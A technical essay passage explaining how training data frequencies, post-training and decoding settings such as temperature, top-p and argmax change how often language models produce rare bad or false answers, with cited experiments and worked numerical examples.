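A model could avoid false statements by only repeating its training data. But it would match the source poorly, because the source keeps producing new statements, and it would be little use for new questions.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction with simple models that choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 true statements about films, each listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and varied how often facts repeated. As the share of facts seen only once rose from zero to 100 percent, the rate of false statements rose from about zero to about 50 percent. This is compatible with the theorem because the models also became less calibrated, which lowers the bound.

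They found the same direction of effect when they fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies. Repeating a few of the examples could reduce false statements. In one model, repeating 5 percent of the examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements by about 40 percent. The extra copies made the model overconfident about those facts, so it sampled less often from the uncertain ones, but they warn that a model might then bring up the repeated facts too often. The best time to repeat examples was also hard to predict, since late repetition increased false statements in the two GPT-2 models, which benefited from early repetition instead.

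Giving up calibration does not remove the problem entirely. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. If all the training data are true, a model can only say something false by innovating. They prove that if there are a million unseen statements for every possible fact, then with 99 percent probability at least 99.99 percent of a model's innovations are false. This bound doesn't depend on dataset size or calibration. More data can reduce the need for new statements, but it doesn't make the ones a model still produces more reliable.

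That strong conclusion depends on strong assumptions. Das and Srivastava follow the original framework in counting a statement as true only if the source could produce it, and they assume that nothing in the training data helps to tell which unseen statements are true. The second assumption can fail, for example when a model that has learned to add produces a correct sum it has never seen. Das and Srivastava also note that feedback on a model's outputs could reduce false statements while still letting the model innovate.

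So even if the developer in the running example deleted all 1,000 bad pairs, the model could still give a bad answer by inventing the safe dose of an obscure drug that the dataset hardly mentions.

### What post-training does to the frequencies

Most people use post-trained models, and post-training need not preserve the frequencies a model learned from its original data. Kalai and Vempala reproduce OpenAI's measurements for GPT-4, released in 2023, in which the model's calibration on a multiple-choice exam got worse after reinforcement learning. They see this as a trade-off, because post-training also reduced false statements.

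In a July 2026 test, reported in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to choose option A with a probability of 70 percent and option B with a probability of 30 percent. It chose A in all 200 separate requests at temperature 1. When they swapped the percentages, its choice moved to B, so the model was using the instruction but always gave the likelier option.

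In the researchers' tests, the model's scores for its top two answers differed by between 3.75 and more than 16 nats. At a gap of 14 nats, the top answer is about 1.2 million times as likely as the second. An operator would need a temperature of nearly 17 to turn this into a 70/30 split, but OpenAI allows a maximum of 2.

Changing the prompt helped little. Jang and colleagues tried seven variations, including worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, on five tasks. They measured total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For a 70/30 target and a 100/0 result, this is 0.30. The average distance was 0.52 for the plain request and 0.43 to 0.52 for the variations. When they asked the model to write the whole distribution in one reply, the distance fell to 0.03.

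To find out whether post-training was responsible, they compared three smaller models with the base models that developers had started from:

| Model | Distance before instruction tuning | Distance after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models were imperfect too, and on the 70/30 task the tuned Llama model was closer to the target than its base model, with a distance of 0.02 instead of 0.15. But the average distance rose after tuning in all three families. More training alone is less likely to be the cause, because a version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of extra tokens, mostly code rather than instructions, had a distance of 0.17, slightly better than the base model.

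Jang and colleagues also subtracted a base model's weights from those of its tuned version and added different amounts of the difference to the base model. The more they added, the further the outputs moved from the target. Adding the full difference raised the probability of Qwen2.5's most likely answer from 0.59 to 0.95 on average.

These results measure how well models match frequencies stated in the prompt, not frequencies in the training data. A model could match its training data perfectly and still fail the 70/30 test if, in that data, requests for a random choice are usually followed by the more popular option. For example, when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78 percent of cases. That is far too often for a random choice, but 42 is a well-known joke answer and may well be more common than 68 after such requests in the training text. Conversely,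 a model could pass the test by following the instruction carefully and still give bad medical advice far more or less often than such advice appears in its training data.

The comparison with base models is better evidence about training frequencies, because it shows that tuning changed how the model responded to the same prompts. A survey experiment is closer to ordinary use, since the prompt included no target. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of American survey respondents, including characteristics such as age, income and party, and had it answer opinion questions as those people. When they repeated a question 50 times with the same description, the model gave the same answer every time in 57 percent of cases. A real person might also repeat an answer, but each description fits many people. The combined answers had a distance of 0.46 from the real survey results, compared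 with 0.22 when the model estimated the distribution directly. The experiment still doesn't measure how closely the model matches training frequencies, because nobody knows how common each opinion was in the training text.

### Why reinforcement learning concentrates probability

Reinforcement learning scores the answers a model generates and makes high-scoring answers more probable. If one answer scores even slightly higher than another, moving probability from the second to the first raises the expected score. The expected score is therefore highest when all the probability is on the best-scoring answer, or divided in any way among answers that tie for best.

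Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, measured by the KL divergence from the new model to the old one. With a penalty of strength β, the best new probability for each answer is proportional to

old probability × exp(score / β)

Suppose the model in the running example starts with 1 percent bad answers, good answers score 1 and bad ones 0, and β is 0.1. The odds of a bad answer then fall by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the rate drops from one in 100 to about one in 2.2 million. If good and bad answers score the same, the rate stays at 1 percent.

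Under the same formula, a rare behaviour can also become common. If the scorer mistakenly rates the bad answer only 0.5 points higher, the odds of that answer rise by a factor of e⁵, about 148, and the model gives it 60 percent of the time. After this kind of training, the scores can matter much more than how common the behaviour was in the original data.

Reinforcement learning is probably not the only cause of the concentration that Jang and colleagues found. Their Mistral model had, according to public descriptions, only supervised fine-tuning, which is likelihood training on example replies. They also measured OLMo-2, a model whose developers have released every stage of its training:

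| Stage of OLMo-2 | Distance from target |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| After preference tuning on pairs of better and worse replies | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers | 0.442 |

The last stage added the least. Fine-tuning may have its effect because example replies are usually confident and consistent, so a model that matches their frequencies will give less varied replies. The model would then still be matching frequencies, but those of a smaller and more uniform dataset.

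The calculation with β also describes the best possible result of reinforcement learning, which real training may not reach. Training can only score answers that the model generates. If a bad answer has a probability of one in a million and training generates 100,000 answers, there is about a 90 percent chance that it never comes up. Training might still make it rarer by penalising similar answers, but could not penalise it directly.

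## How temperature and argmax decoding change the rate of a minority behaviour

After training, operators can change how often a model gives bad answers by changing its decoding settings. Lowering the temperature usually makes a rare behaviour rarer, but it can make the behaviour more common if the bad answers vary less in their wording than the good ones.

### One choice between good and bad

For a single choice among options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, temperature T gives option i the probability

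pᵢ^(1/T) / [p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + …]

When a model chooses between two options, sampling at temperature T raises the odds of one against the other to the power 1/T. If "good" has a probability of 99 percent and "bad" 1 percent at T = 1, the odds of a bad answer are 1 to 99. At T = 0.5 they become 1 to 99², or 1 to 9,801.

| Temperature | Rate of bad answers |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.1 percent |
| 1 | 1 percent |
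| 0.7 | 0.14 percent |
| 0.5 | 0.01 percent |
| 0.25 | about one in 96 million |
| Argmax | zero |

The effect is weaker for a larger minority. A behaviour with a rate of 10 percent falls to 4.2 percent at T = 0.7 and to 1.2 percent at T = 0.5. Because the formula uses only probabilities and does not measure quality, lowering the temperature makes a bad answer more common when it is the majority answer. A bad answer with a rate of 60 percent rises to 69 percent at T = 0.5.

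Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that changing the temperature of a single choice never changes the ranking of the options, and that lowering it never makes the choice less certain. They warn that this doesn't carry over to averages across many inputs. Suppose that one question in 60 gets a bad answer 60 percent of the time, perhaps because of a popular myth, and that the other 59 never do. The overall rate at T = 1 is 1 percent, as in the running example. Argmax raises it to 1.7 percent, because the model now gives the bad answer to that question every time.

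### Deleting unlikely tokens

Temperature leaves every token with some probability, however small. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, explains why this is a problem in long answers. If the implausible tokens have a combined probability of 3 percent at each step, a 500-token answer will almost certainly contain at least one, and the model then has to continue from it. Many operators therefore delete the least likely tokens before sampling and rescale the rest. There are three common rules:

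- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches p, which is often 0.9 to 0.95.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's.

Aboulalaâ describes top-p as the default in deployed conversational systems. Its advantage over top-k is that the number of tokens it keeps varies with the context. One or two tokens may be enough to reach the threshold after "The capital of France is", but "The story begins with" may have hundreds of reasonable continuations.

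Temperature shrinks a minority gradually, but these rules either delete it or leave it nearly untouched. Here is what they do to a choice between two options:

| Setting | Minority at 1 percent | Minority at 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| T = 0.7 | 0.14 percent | 4.2 percent |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 1 percent | 10 percent |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 0 | 10 percent |
| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | 0 | 10 percent |

A minority option can become slightly more likely if the decoding rule keeps it and deletes other tokens, because the remaining probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. If the deleted tokens had a combined probability of 5 percent, an option at 1 percent rises to about 1.05 percent.

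Operators often combine temperature with top-p, and by convention temperature is applied first. At T = 0.7, the 10 percent minority falls to 4.2 percent. Top-p with a threshold of 0.95 then removes it entirely, because the majority's 95.8 percent already exceeds the threshold. Neither setting would have removed the minority on its own.

### When the good answers have many wordings

So far each answer has been a single option. Suppose instead that the good answer can be worded in 198 ways, each with a probability of 0.5 percent, and the bad answer in only one, with a probability of 1 percent. The model still answers badly 1 percent of the time at T = 1, but the bad wording is now twice as probable as any single good one.

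Suppose a model gives one bad wording a probability of 0.01 and each of 198 good wordings a probability of 0.005. We can apply temperature to whole responses by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 0.5, the bad wording gets a weight of 0.01² = 0.0001, and the good wordings together get 198 × 0.005² = 0.00495. The rate of bad answers is therefore 0.0001 / 0.00505, or about 2 percent, up from 1 percent. It reaches 7.5 percent at T = 0.25 and 84 percent at T = 0.1. A search for the single most probable response would return the bad wording, and so dangerous advice, every time.

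Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that a bad output can be the most probable one even in a perfectly trained model. In their example, a small share of the dataset comes from a set of ten bad outputs. For translating a short sentence with 20 equally good translations, the most probable output stays good until the bad share reaches one third. For writing a paper's abstract, with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good versions, a bad output becomes the most probable one at a share of about 8 in 10³⁰, though sampling from the same model would almost never produce a bad output. By the same calculation, the threshold for 198 good wordings and one bad one is 0.5 percent, which the running example already exceeds.

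They also describe the opposite case, in which each word in a set of good 100-word stories is misspelled with a probability of one in ten. A sampled story then has ten errors on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none. But the most probable story has no errors, because each word is more likely to be right than wrong. Most samples contain misspellings because errors can fall in many different places, but each particular misspelled story is less probable than the clean one.

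Yoshida and colleagues then used an exact search to find the most probable outputs of several real models. For many inputs, the most probable output was an empty response:

| Model | Inputs with an empty most-probable output |
|---|---|
| Chinese–English translation model | 57.7 percent |
| LLaMA-7B, a base model | 70.7 percent |
| Alpaca, LLaMA tuned on instructions | 16 percent |
| Guanaco, LLaMA tuned for chat | 7.7 percent |

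These models are old, but the pattern fits the explanation. An open-ended request has many possible answers that share the probability, while an empty output is a single sequence. When LLaMA's most probable output was not empty, the prompt was usually a factual question with a single answer. The translation model's most probable output was empty more often for longer sentences, because the probability of an empty output fell with length but the probability of any particular translation fell faster.

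### Tempering one token at a time

The usual temperature setting applies to one token at a time. Applying temperature to whole responses is difficult because rescaling their probabilities would require a sum over every response the model could give. Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, call the token-by-token method myopic and propose a way to train models to approximate whole-response temperature scaling.

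*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves that tempering whole responses differs from tempering each token. Whole-response tempering raises the probability of each complete response to a power, then adds up the results for responses that share a token. Token-level tempering adds up the probabilities first, then raises the total to a power. Suppose 198 good wordings, each with probability 0.005, begin with the same token, and one bad wording, with probability 0.01, begins with another. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so the good token's weight is 198 × 0.005², or about 0.005, under whole-response tempering and (198 × 0.005)², or about 0.98, under token-level tempering. The bad token's weight is 0.01², or 0.0001, under both. Whole-response tempering therefore doubles the bad rate from 1 percent to about 2 percent, while token-level tempering cuts it to about 0.01 percent.

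Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, give an exact formula for the gap. For any two tokens a and b that could come next,

odds of a against b (whole-response) = odds of a against b (token-level) × exp[(1/T − 1) × (H_b − H_a)]

Here H_a and H_b are the Rényi entropies of order 1/T of the text that follows each token. Rényi entropy measures how varied the continuations are, and for N equally likely continuations it equals ln N. If a is the bad opening, with one continuation, and b is the good opening, with 198, the correction at T = 0.5 multiplies the token-level odds by 198, raising them from 1 in 9,801 to about 1 in 50, or 2 percent.

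*Scalable Power Sampling*, a 2026 paper on sharpening whole responses cheaply, *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), shows that the two methods agree exactly at the final token, where nothing remains to be written. More generally, token-level tempering has the same effect as whole-response tempering if one choice settles the entire answer. How the bad rate responds therefore depends on where the good and bad answers diverge. The following table gives the rates under token-level tempering for four arrangements of the same 199 wordings:

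| How the answers begin | T = 0.5 | T = 0.25 | Argmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| All good wordings share one first token, and the bad one has another | 0.01 percent | one in 96 million | never bad |
| Good wordings share 18 first tokens, 11 wordings to each, and the bad one has its own | 0.18 percent | 0.006 percent | never bad |
| Every wording has its own first token | 2.0 percent | 7.5 percent | always bad |
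| As in the row above, but the bad wording shares its first token with one good wording | 3.5 percent | 27 percent | always bad |

In the last row, token-level tempering raises the bad rate more than whole-response tempering would. The shared first token has a probability of 1.5 percent, three times that of any other, so lowering the temperature makes it more likely. After that token, the bad continuation is twice as probable as the good one, so lowering the temperature makes the bad continuation more likely too.

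Truncation doesn't help in these last two arrangements either, because the bad answer's first token is the most probable. If every wording has its own first token, top-k with k = 50 keeps the bad wording and 49 of the good ones, which raises the rate of bad answers from 1 percent to 3.9 percent.

These arrangements are artificial. Many good answers to a question share their first few words, which makes the upper rows more realistic for short factual answers. Whole-response tempering can also be approximated in practice. In Karan and Du's method, the model writes an answer, picks a random point in it and rewrites everything from there. The method keeps either the old or the new version, using a rule based on their probabilities, and then repeats the process. They report that on some reasoning tests, a base model sampled this way nearly matches one trained with reinforcement learning. Tomihari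 and Sato train a model on such samples so that it gives sharpened answers without the extra computation.

### The condition for suppression

Tomihari and Sato show that whether sharpening whole responses improves them depends on the covariance between a response's quality and its log probability. In the running example, lowering the temperature a little reduces the bad rate if the bad responses have a lower average log probability than the good ones, and increases it if they have a higher one.

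If good answers are 99 times as common as bad ones overall, and the wordings within each group are equally probable, the effect of lowering the temperature depends on how many good wordings there are for each bad one. Lowering it suppresses the bad behaviour if there are fewer than 99, because each good wording is then more probable than each bad one, and amplifies it if there are more than 99.

The same test applies to token-level tempering at each point where good and bad answers diverge, with tokens in place of wordings. If there is one bad first token, the bad rate falls with 18 good first tokens, because the ratio is below 99, and rises with 198. If answers diverge at several points, the effects multiply, as in the last row of the table. Under argmax, the result depends only on whether the chain of most probable tokens leads to a good answer or a bad one.

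Low temperature should suppress scattered mistakes well. If 1,000 bad answers contain hundreds of unrelated errors, each error has a tiny probability compared with the usual answer. A stock phrase, a copied myth or an empty reply is harder to suppress, especially if the question is open-ended and good answers begin in different ways. A bad rate measured at T = 1 doesn't show which case applies, so an operator has to sample and judge answers at the temperature users will get.

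Another option, called self-consistency, is to take the majority over meanings instead of wordings. The operator samples several answers at T = 1, groups those that agree, and returns one from the largest group. With eight samples in the many-wordings example, this would return the bad answer less than once in a million attempts, because all 198 good wordings count as the same answer.

Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, tested how whole-response sharpening beforehand affects such votes. They drew eight answers to each coding, mathematics and physics problem from three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. They counted the votes once with equal weights and once with weights proportional to the cube of each answer's probability, which imitates whole-response tempering at T = 0.25.

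The weighted vote did worse in seven of the nine combinations of model and test. In the worst case, a model's score on olympiad-style mathematics fell from 34.1 to 15.7 percent. Two models improved slightly on coding.

In one setting that Yang and colleagues examined closely, sharpening raised the average probability of a correct answer from 43 to 46 percent, but it raised the probability of the strongest wrong answer more. On average, the correct answer went from leading the strongest wrong answer by 13 percentage points to trailing it by 7. Their explanation, which matches the many-wordings example, is that several moderately probable lines of reasoning may lead to the correct answer, and sharpening lets one highly probable wrong line outweigh them all.

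They also point out that the same temperature can have very different effects on different problems, because the effect depends on the gap in log probability between answers. If two answers differ by 1 nat, cubing their probabilities gives the likelier one about 20 times the vote of the other. If they differ by 10 nats, the ratio is about 10 trillion, and one answer effectively decides the vote. The experiment may exaggerate the harm somewhat, since it reweighted a fixed pool of eight answers instead of drawing new ones from the sharpened distribution.

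### What low temperature costs

Low temperature removes unusual text whether it is good or bad. Aboulalaâ compares the most probable text to a run of coin tosses. If a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, the most probable run of 100 tosses is all heads, but a typical run has about ten tails. Human writing also contains a fair number of surprising words. Text made only of the most predictable words tends to fall into loops, because a phrase that has just occurred becomes more likely to occur again. Aboulalaâ notes that developers of conversational systems have largely abandoned beam search for the same reason.

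Higher temperatures reduce repetitive loops but increase false statements. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 95 questions that ask for lists, such as the colours of the Olympic rings. Each prompt asked for 25 items, more than exist, so the model was bound to run out of correct ones. The study sampled five lists per question from Pythia-12B, an open base model, at a range of temperatures. As the temperature rose, the model repeated itself less, but it invented more items and gave fewer correct ones. One reason it gave fewer correct items is that sampling can miss the most likely token. If the first token of a correct item has a probability of 51 percent, argmax always picks it, while sampling at T = 1 misses it almost half the time.

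The trade-off favours high temperature less than it may seem to, because a reader can spot a repeated item at once but has to look up an invented one. A developer who measures bad behaviour by counting only falsehoods could also miss a decline in usefulness, since a model at low temperature may make fewer false statements partly because it repeats itself. Pythia-12B is an old model with no instruction tuning, so the size of the effect may well be different in current models.

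Another drawback of lowering the temperature is that outputs become less varied. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes precision, the share of a model's outputs that are plausible, from recall, the share of plausible outputs that the model covers. It shows that lowering the temperature can improve precision, but that raising it often fails to improve recall.

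In one example from Verine and colleagues, 20 of the 100 possible tokens at one step in a text are acceptable. The model gives those 20 a combined probability of 85 percent and spreads the other 15 percent over the 80 unacceptable ones. At T = 0.5, the combined probability of the unacceptable tokens falls to 0.8 percent. At T = 2, it rises to 46 percent because there are so many of them. Most of the extra variety is therefore nonsense. The researchers conclude that developers who want both quality and variety should train for broad coverage and then lower the temperature, because raising it can't reliably restore variety that training has removed.

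Lowering the temperature can make whole texts slightly more varied. Mattei and Loureiro describe a model that writes two tokens. The first choice is split 51 to 49 percent. After the likelier token, the second choice is again 51 to 49, but after the other token it is 99 to 1. As the temperature falls, the model picks the likelier first token more often, so the second choice is more often the uncertain one. The entropy of the whole text rises from about 1.05 nats at T = 0.5 to 1.08 nats at T = 0.1. It still falls to zero as the temperature approaches zero, and nobody has shown how often such a rise happens in real models.

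### Reliability across temperatures

The choice between T = 1 and argmax may matter less for many current models than these calculations suggest, because post-training has concentrated their probabilities. In *Reliability Under Randomness*, Grover (2025) gave three open models 240 arithmetic problems. Each model answered every problem once with argmax and four times at each of three temperatures, for a total of 9,360 answers.

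| Model | Argmax | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B, instruction-tuned | 30.4 percent | 30.1 percent | 30.4 percent | 30.3 percent |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | 11.7 percent | 11.8 percent | 11.5 percent | 12.1 percent |
| OLMoE-7B, a base model | 5.8 percent | 6.0 percent | 4.9 percent | 3.8 percent |

Temperature hardly changed the accuracy of the two tuned models, but the base model became less accurate as temperature rose. Grover attributes the difference to instruction tuning. This is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it, because the base model also differs from the others in size and design, and Grover did not test a tuned version of it. The decline was also small, from about 14 correct answers to about nine. Grover scored the first whole number in each reply, which may have penalised the base model for adding unrequested explanations.

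The tuned models' results show that lowering the temperature can't remove errors that a model makes by default. Even under argmax, Mixtral got about 70 percent of the problems wrong, so its default answer to most of them was wrong. Jang and colleagues also found cases in which GPT-4o's top answer was overwhelmingly more probable than the second. In those cases, lowering the temperature brings almost no further benefit if the second answer is the bad one, and if the top answer is bad, users will get it at any ordinary setting.

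## When the most common action is better than any demonstrator

If a model matches its training data, its most probable answer is the one that demonstrators give most often, and this can be better than what any single demonstrator usually gives. Zhang and colleagues call this denoising and explain it as a vote. For example, a weak chess player may play sensibly for most of a game and then blunder badly. If each player blunders differently, the sensible moves still get the most votes.

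### Voting among demonstrators

Suppose demonstrators answer a hard question correctly 40 percent of the time, and their wrong answers are split evenly among 12 mistakes, at 5 percent each. A model that matches these frequencies is also right 40 percent of the time at T = 1. At T = 0.5, the right answer has a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and the mistakes together have 12 × 0.05² = 0.03, so the model is right about 84 percent of the time. Argmax always gives the right answer, because no single mistake is as common.

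Each training answer acts as a vote. If every demonstrator always gives the same answer to a question, the model's probability for an answer is the share of demonstrators who give it, and argmax picks the answer that the most demonstrators give. A demonstrator who gives varying answers in effect splits one vote among them. Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote, but "plurality" is more exact, because the winner only needs more votes than each rival.

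The most common action can be right even if every demonstrator is usually wrong. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two demonstrators who each prefer a different bad action. Suppose both take the good action 40 percent of the time, and otherwise one takes bad action A and the other takes bad action B. Averaged across the two, the good action is taken 40 percent of the time and each bad action 30 percent. Under argmax, a model of either demonstrator alone would always choose a bad action, but a model of both would always choose the good one.

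Whether the most common answer is right depends on how many ways there are to be wrong. On a yes-or-no question, everyone who is wrong gives the same answer. If demonstrators are right 40 percent of the time, 60 percent of their answers are the same wrong one, and argmax always gives it, even if the demonstrators make their errors independently. The right answer can also fail to be the most common if it is split among many wordings, as in the earlier example with 198 good wordings.

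The vote is also limited to actions that demonstrators already take. Zhang and colleagues stress that denoising is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

### The argmax condition

Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, sampling at temperature 1 can't beat the best demonstrator (Proposition 1). They also prove that argmax earns a higher average reward than the best demonstrator if and only if sampling does too at every temperature below some threshold less than 1 (Proposition 2).

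The proof relies on the model's expected reward approaching the reward of argmax as the temperature approaches zero. If argmax beats the best demonstrator by any margin, sampling at a low enough temperature must beat that demonstrator too. The converse holds because the range of temperatures includes zero, where sampling is the same as argmax. The proposition doesn't establish how low the temperature must be, or whether argmax is better in any particular case.

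The temperature in these proofs differs from the usual decoding temperature. Zhang and colleagues give each option with probability q a weight of exp(q/τ), where τ is their temperature. Ordinary decoding uses ln q in place of q, which gives a weight of q^(1/T), where T is the ordinary temperature. Unlike T, τ changes the model's probabilities even when it is set to 1. In the running example, "good" would have a weight of e^0.99 and "bad" a weight of e^0.01, so the model would give bad answers 27 percent of the time instead of 1 percent. To bring the rate back to 1 percent, τ would have to be about 0.21.

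The results for low temperatures hold under both definitions. In each, an option's weight relative to the top option is exp(−gap/temperature), where the gap is how far it falls short of the top option. The formal definition measures the gap in probabilities and the ordinary one in log probabilities, but both rank the options in the same order. As the temperature approaches zero, the relative weight of every option except the top one goes to zero. The choice of definition only affects how low the temperature must be for the top option to dominate. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues use the ordinary convention, in which a temperature of 1 gives the original distribution.

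### Careless experts and narrow specialists

Proposition 3 covers a single demonstrator who knows the best answer but is careless. With probability ρ, the demonstrator picks at random from all N possible answers, and otherwise gives the best one. If there is only one best answer, its probability is 1 − ρ + ρ/N and every other answer's is ρ/N, a lead of 1 − ρ. Argmax therefore always picks the best answer when ρ < 1, so a model that uses it can outperform its only demonstrator.

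The correct answer's lead can be very small. With 20 possible answers and ρ = 0.95, the demonstrator is right 9.75 percent of the time and makes each mistake 4.75 percent of the time. Argmax would still always be right, but sampling at T = 0.5 would be right only 18 percent of the time, and the temperature would have to fall to about 0.1 to reach 99 percent. The proposition also assumes unlimited data. A learner using counts alone would need several hundred answers to the same question to identify the best one reliably.

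Proposition 4 covers several demonstrators who are each perfect on one topic and guess at random on all others. Suppose there are ten demonstrators, ten equally common topics, and 20 possible answers to each question. On any question, one demonstrator knows the answer and nine guess. The right answer therefore makes up (1 + 9 × 0.05)/10, or 14.5 percent, of their answers on average, and each wrong answer makes up 4.5 percent. Each demonstrator is also right 14.5 percent of the time over all topics, but argmax, which picks the most common answer, is always right.

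Zhang and colleagues require the test questions to come from at least two of the topics. If all of them came from one topic, the specialist in that topic would already have a perfect score, and the model could at best match that score.

One specialist can outvote nine people here only because the nine guess at random. If just two of them share a misconception about a question, argmax always gets that question wrong. The share of their mistaken answer rises to (2 + 7 × 0.05)/10, or 23.5 percent, and the right answer's share falls to 13.5 percent.

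### When many demonstrators make the same mistake

Suppose that 40 percent of answers to the hard question are still right, but 45 percent now give the same wrong answer. The remaining 15 percent are split among three other mistakes, at 5 percent each. The table compares this with the original case of 12 scattered mistakes.

| Temperature | Right answers if errors are scattered | Right answers if 45 percent share an error |
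|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 percent | 40 percent |
| 0.7 | 62 percent | 43 percent |
| 0.5 | 84 percent | 43 percent |
| 0.25 | 99.7 percent | 38 percent |
| 0.1 | nearly 100 percent | 24 percent |
| Argmax | 100 percent | 0 |

When demonstrators share a mistake, moderately lower temperatures help a little because the three minor mistakes become rarer. At still lower temperatures, the shared mistake dominates. A developer who compared only T = 1 with T = 0.7 might conclude that lower temperatures are safer and then choose argmax, which is always wrong here.

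More data of the same kind makes this worse. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that a plurality vote over repeated samples from a model settles on the model's most common answer, right or wrong. The same reasoning applies to votes among demonstrators. If 100 people drawn from the population in the example answer the question, the right answer beats the shared mistake by luck about 29 percent of the time. With 1,000 people, this falls to about 4 percent.

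Bay and Yearick also measured how often the right answer is the most common one despite making up less than half of the answers, because the errors are scattered. They used 256 answers from a small Llama model to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. The model gave the right answer more than half the time on 20 percent of the problems, but the right answer was the most common one on 45 percent, so on about a quarter of the problems it was the most common without a majority. The right answer appeared at least once on 88 percent of the problems, so on 43 percent the model produced it but gave a wrong answer more often.

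Denoising can work even when errors are correlated, although people often state independence as a requirement. *Odds Law* (2026) has a theorem about majority votes in which each voter's chance of being right depends on a shared circumstance, such as whether the question contains a trap. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is wrong approaches the probability that the circumstance makes each voter right less than half the time. If no circumstance does this, correlation only increases the number of voters needed to reach the right result. If one question in ten contains a trap that does, even a very large vote will get about one question in ten wrong.

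In the running example, suppose that ten of the 1,000 demonstrators believe the same myth about painkillers and the other 990 give good advice. The myth makes up only 1 percent of the answers, so argmax suppresses it if the good advice has a common form. Argmax reproduces a shared mistake when that mistake is more common than the right answer to a particular question, as in the earlier example where one question in 60 usually got a bad answer.

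A model can be more accurate on average than every demonstrator and still amplify a shared mistake. Suppose each demonstrator has a 40 percent chance of answering any question correctly. On 60 percent of questions, their errors are scattered, so the right answer is the most common one. On each of the other 40 percent, a shared mistake takes 45 percent of the answers. A model that always gives the most common answer is right on 60 percent of questions, while each demonstrator is right on 40 percent. But shared mistakes make up 40 percent of the model's answers, compared with 18 percent of the training answers.

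### Evidence that models make the mistakes people share

Whether argmax inherits popular mistakes in practice depends partly on how human-like models' errors are. *Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, 2023) tested three OpenAI models on 61 problems based on a theory of human reasoning. In one, a hand of cards contains at least an ace and a queen, or at least a king and a jack. You learn that it contains an ace. Most people conclude that it also contains a queen, but it could hold just an ace, a king and a jack.

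According to the theory, people treat the first statement as a question about which of two situations they are in, and the ace as the answer. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica counted a response as a human-like fallacy if it was wrong in the way the theory predicts.

| Model | Correct answers | Human-like fallacies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 56 percent | 18 percent |
| GPT-3.5 | 48 percent | 33 percent |
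| GPT-4 | 64 percent | 34 percent |

GPT-4 made fewer errors than GPT-3. If no response counted as both correct and fallacious, the predicted fallacies, which people also tend to commit, made up about 41 percent of GPT-3's wrong answers and about 94 percent of GPT-4's. But the result depends on how the researchers asked. When they stated the fallacious conclusion and asked whether it followed, GPT-3 agreed in 18 percent of cases and GPT-4 in 20 percent, a difference that could easily be chance.

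Koralus and Wang-Maścianica suggest that a model could learn such fallacies from good reasoning. Given "if there is an ace, there is a king" and "there is an ace", people correctly conclude that there is a king. According to the theory, they reach this conclusion by the same question-and-answer steps that lead them to the wrong conclusion about the queen. A model that learned these steps from correct arguments might apply them where they fail. If so, a fallacy could be the model's most common answer even though it is rare in the training data, and deleting every fallacious example would not remove it. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, because it examined only the models' answers.

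Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, repeated the comparison with 38 models from many developers. They generated 383 new problems, each designed so that the theory predicts a fallacy, and set them in unusual contexts such as alchemy to make memorised answers less likely. Models that users rated higher on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, tended to make human-like fallacies in a larger share of their wrong answers, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.36. The ratings were unrelated to how many problems a model got right, and the average model got 41 percent right.

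Reversing the order of the premises, which helps people avoid such fallacies, also helped the models. It corrected between 20 and 88 percent of the fallacious answers, depending on the model. This makes it less likely that the models and people give the same wrong answers by coincidence. Richardson and colleagues make no claim about the cause, but they mention that stronger models may have trained on more fallacious human reasoning, or that post-training may make models reason more alike.

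*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) provides a broader test, using 3,202 multiple-choice questions in ordinary school subjects with records of students' answers. Each question had one right option and three wrong ones, so a model that erred at random would pick the students' most common wrong answer in a third of its errors. Ten Llama and Qwen models picked it in 49 to 59 percent of their errors when they chose a letter from a list. When the researchers instead scored the text of each option separately, without showing the model the alternatives, the range was 39 to 44 percent.

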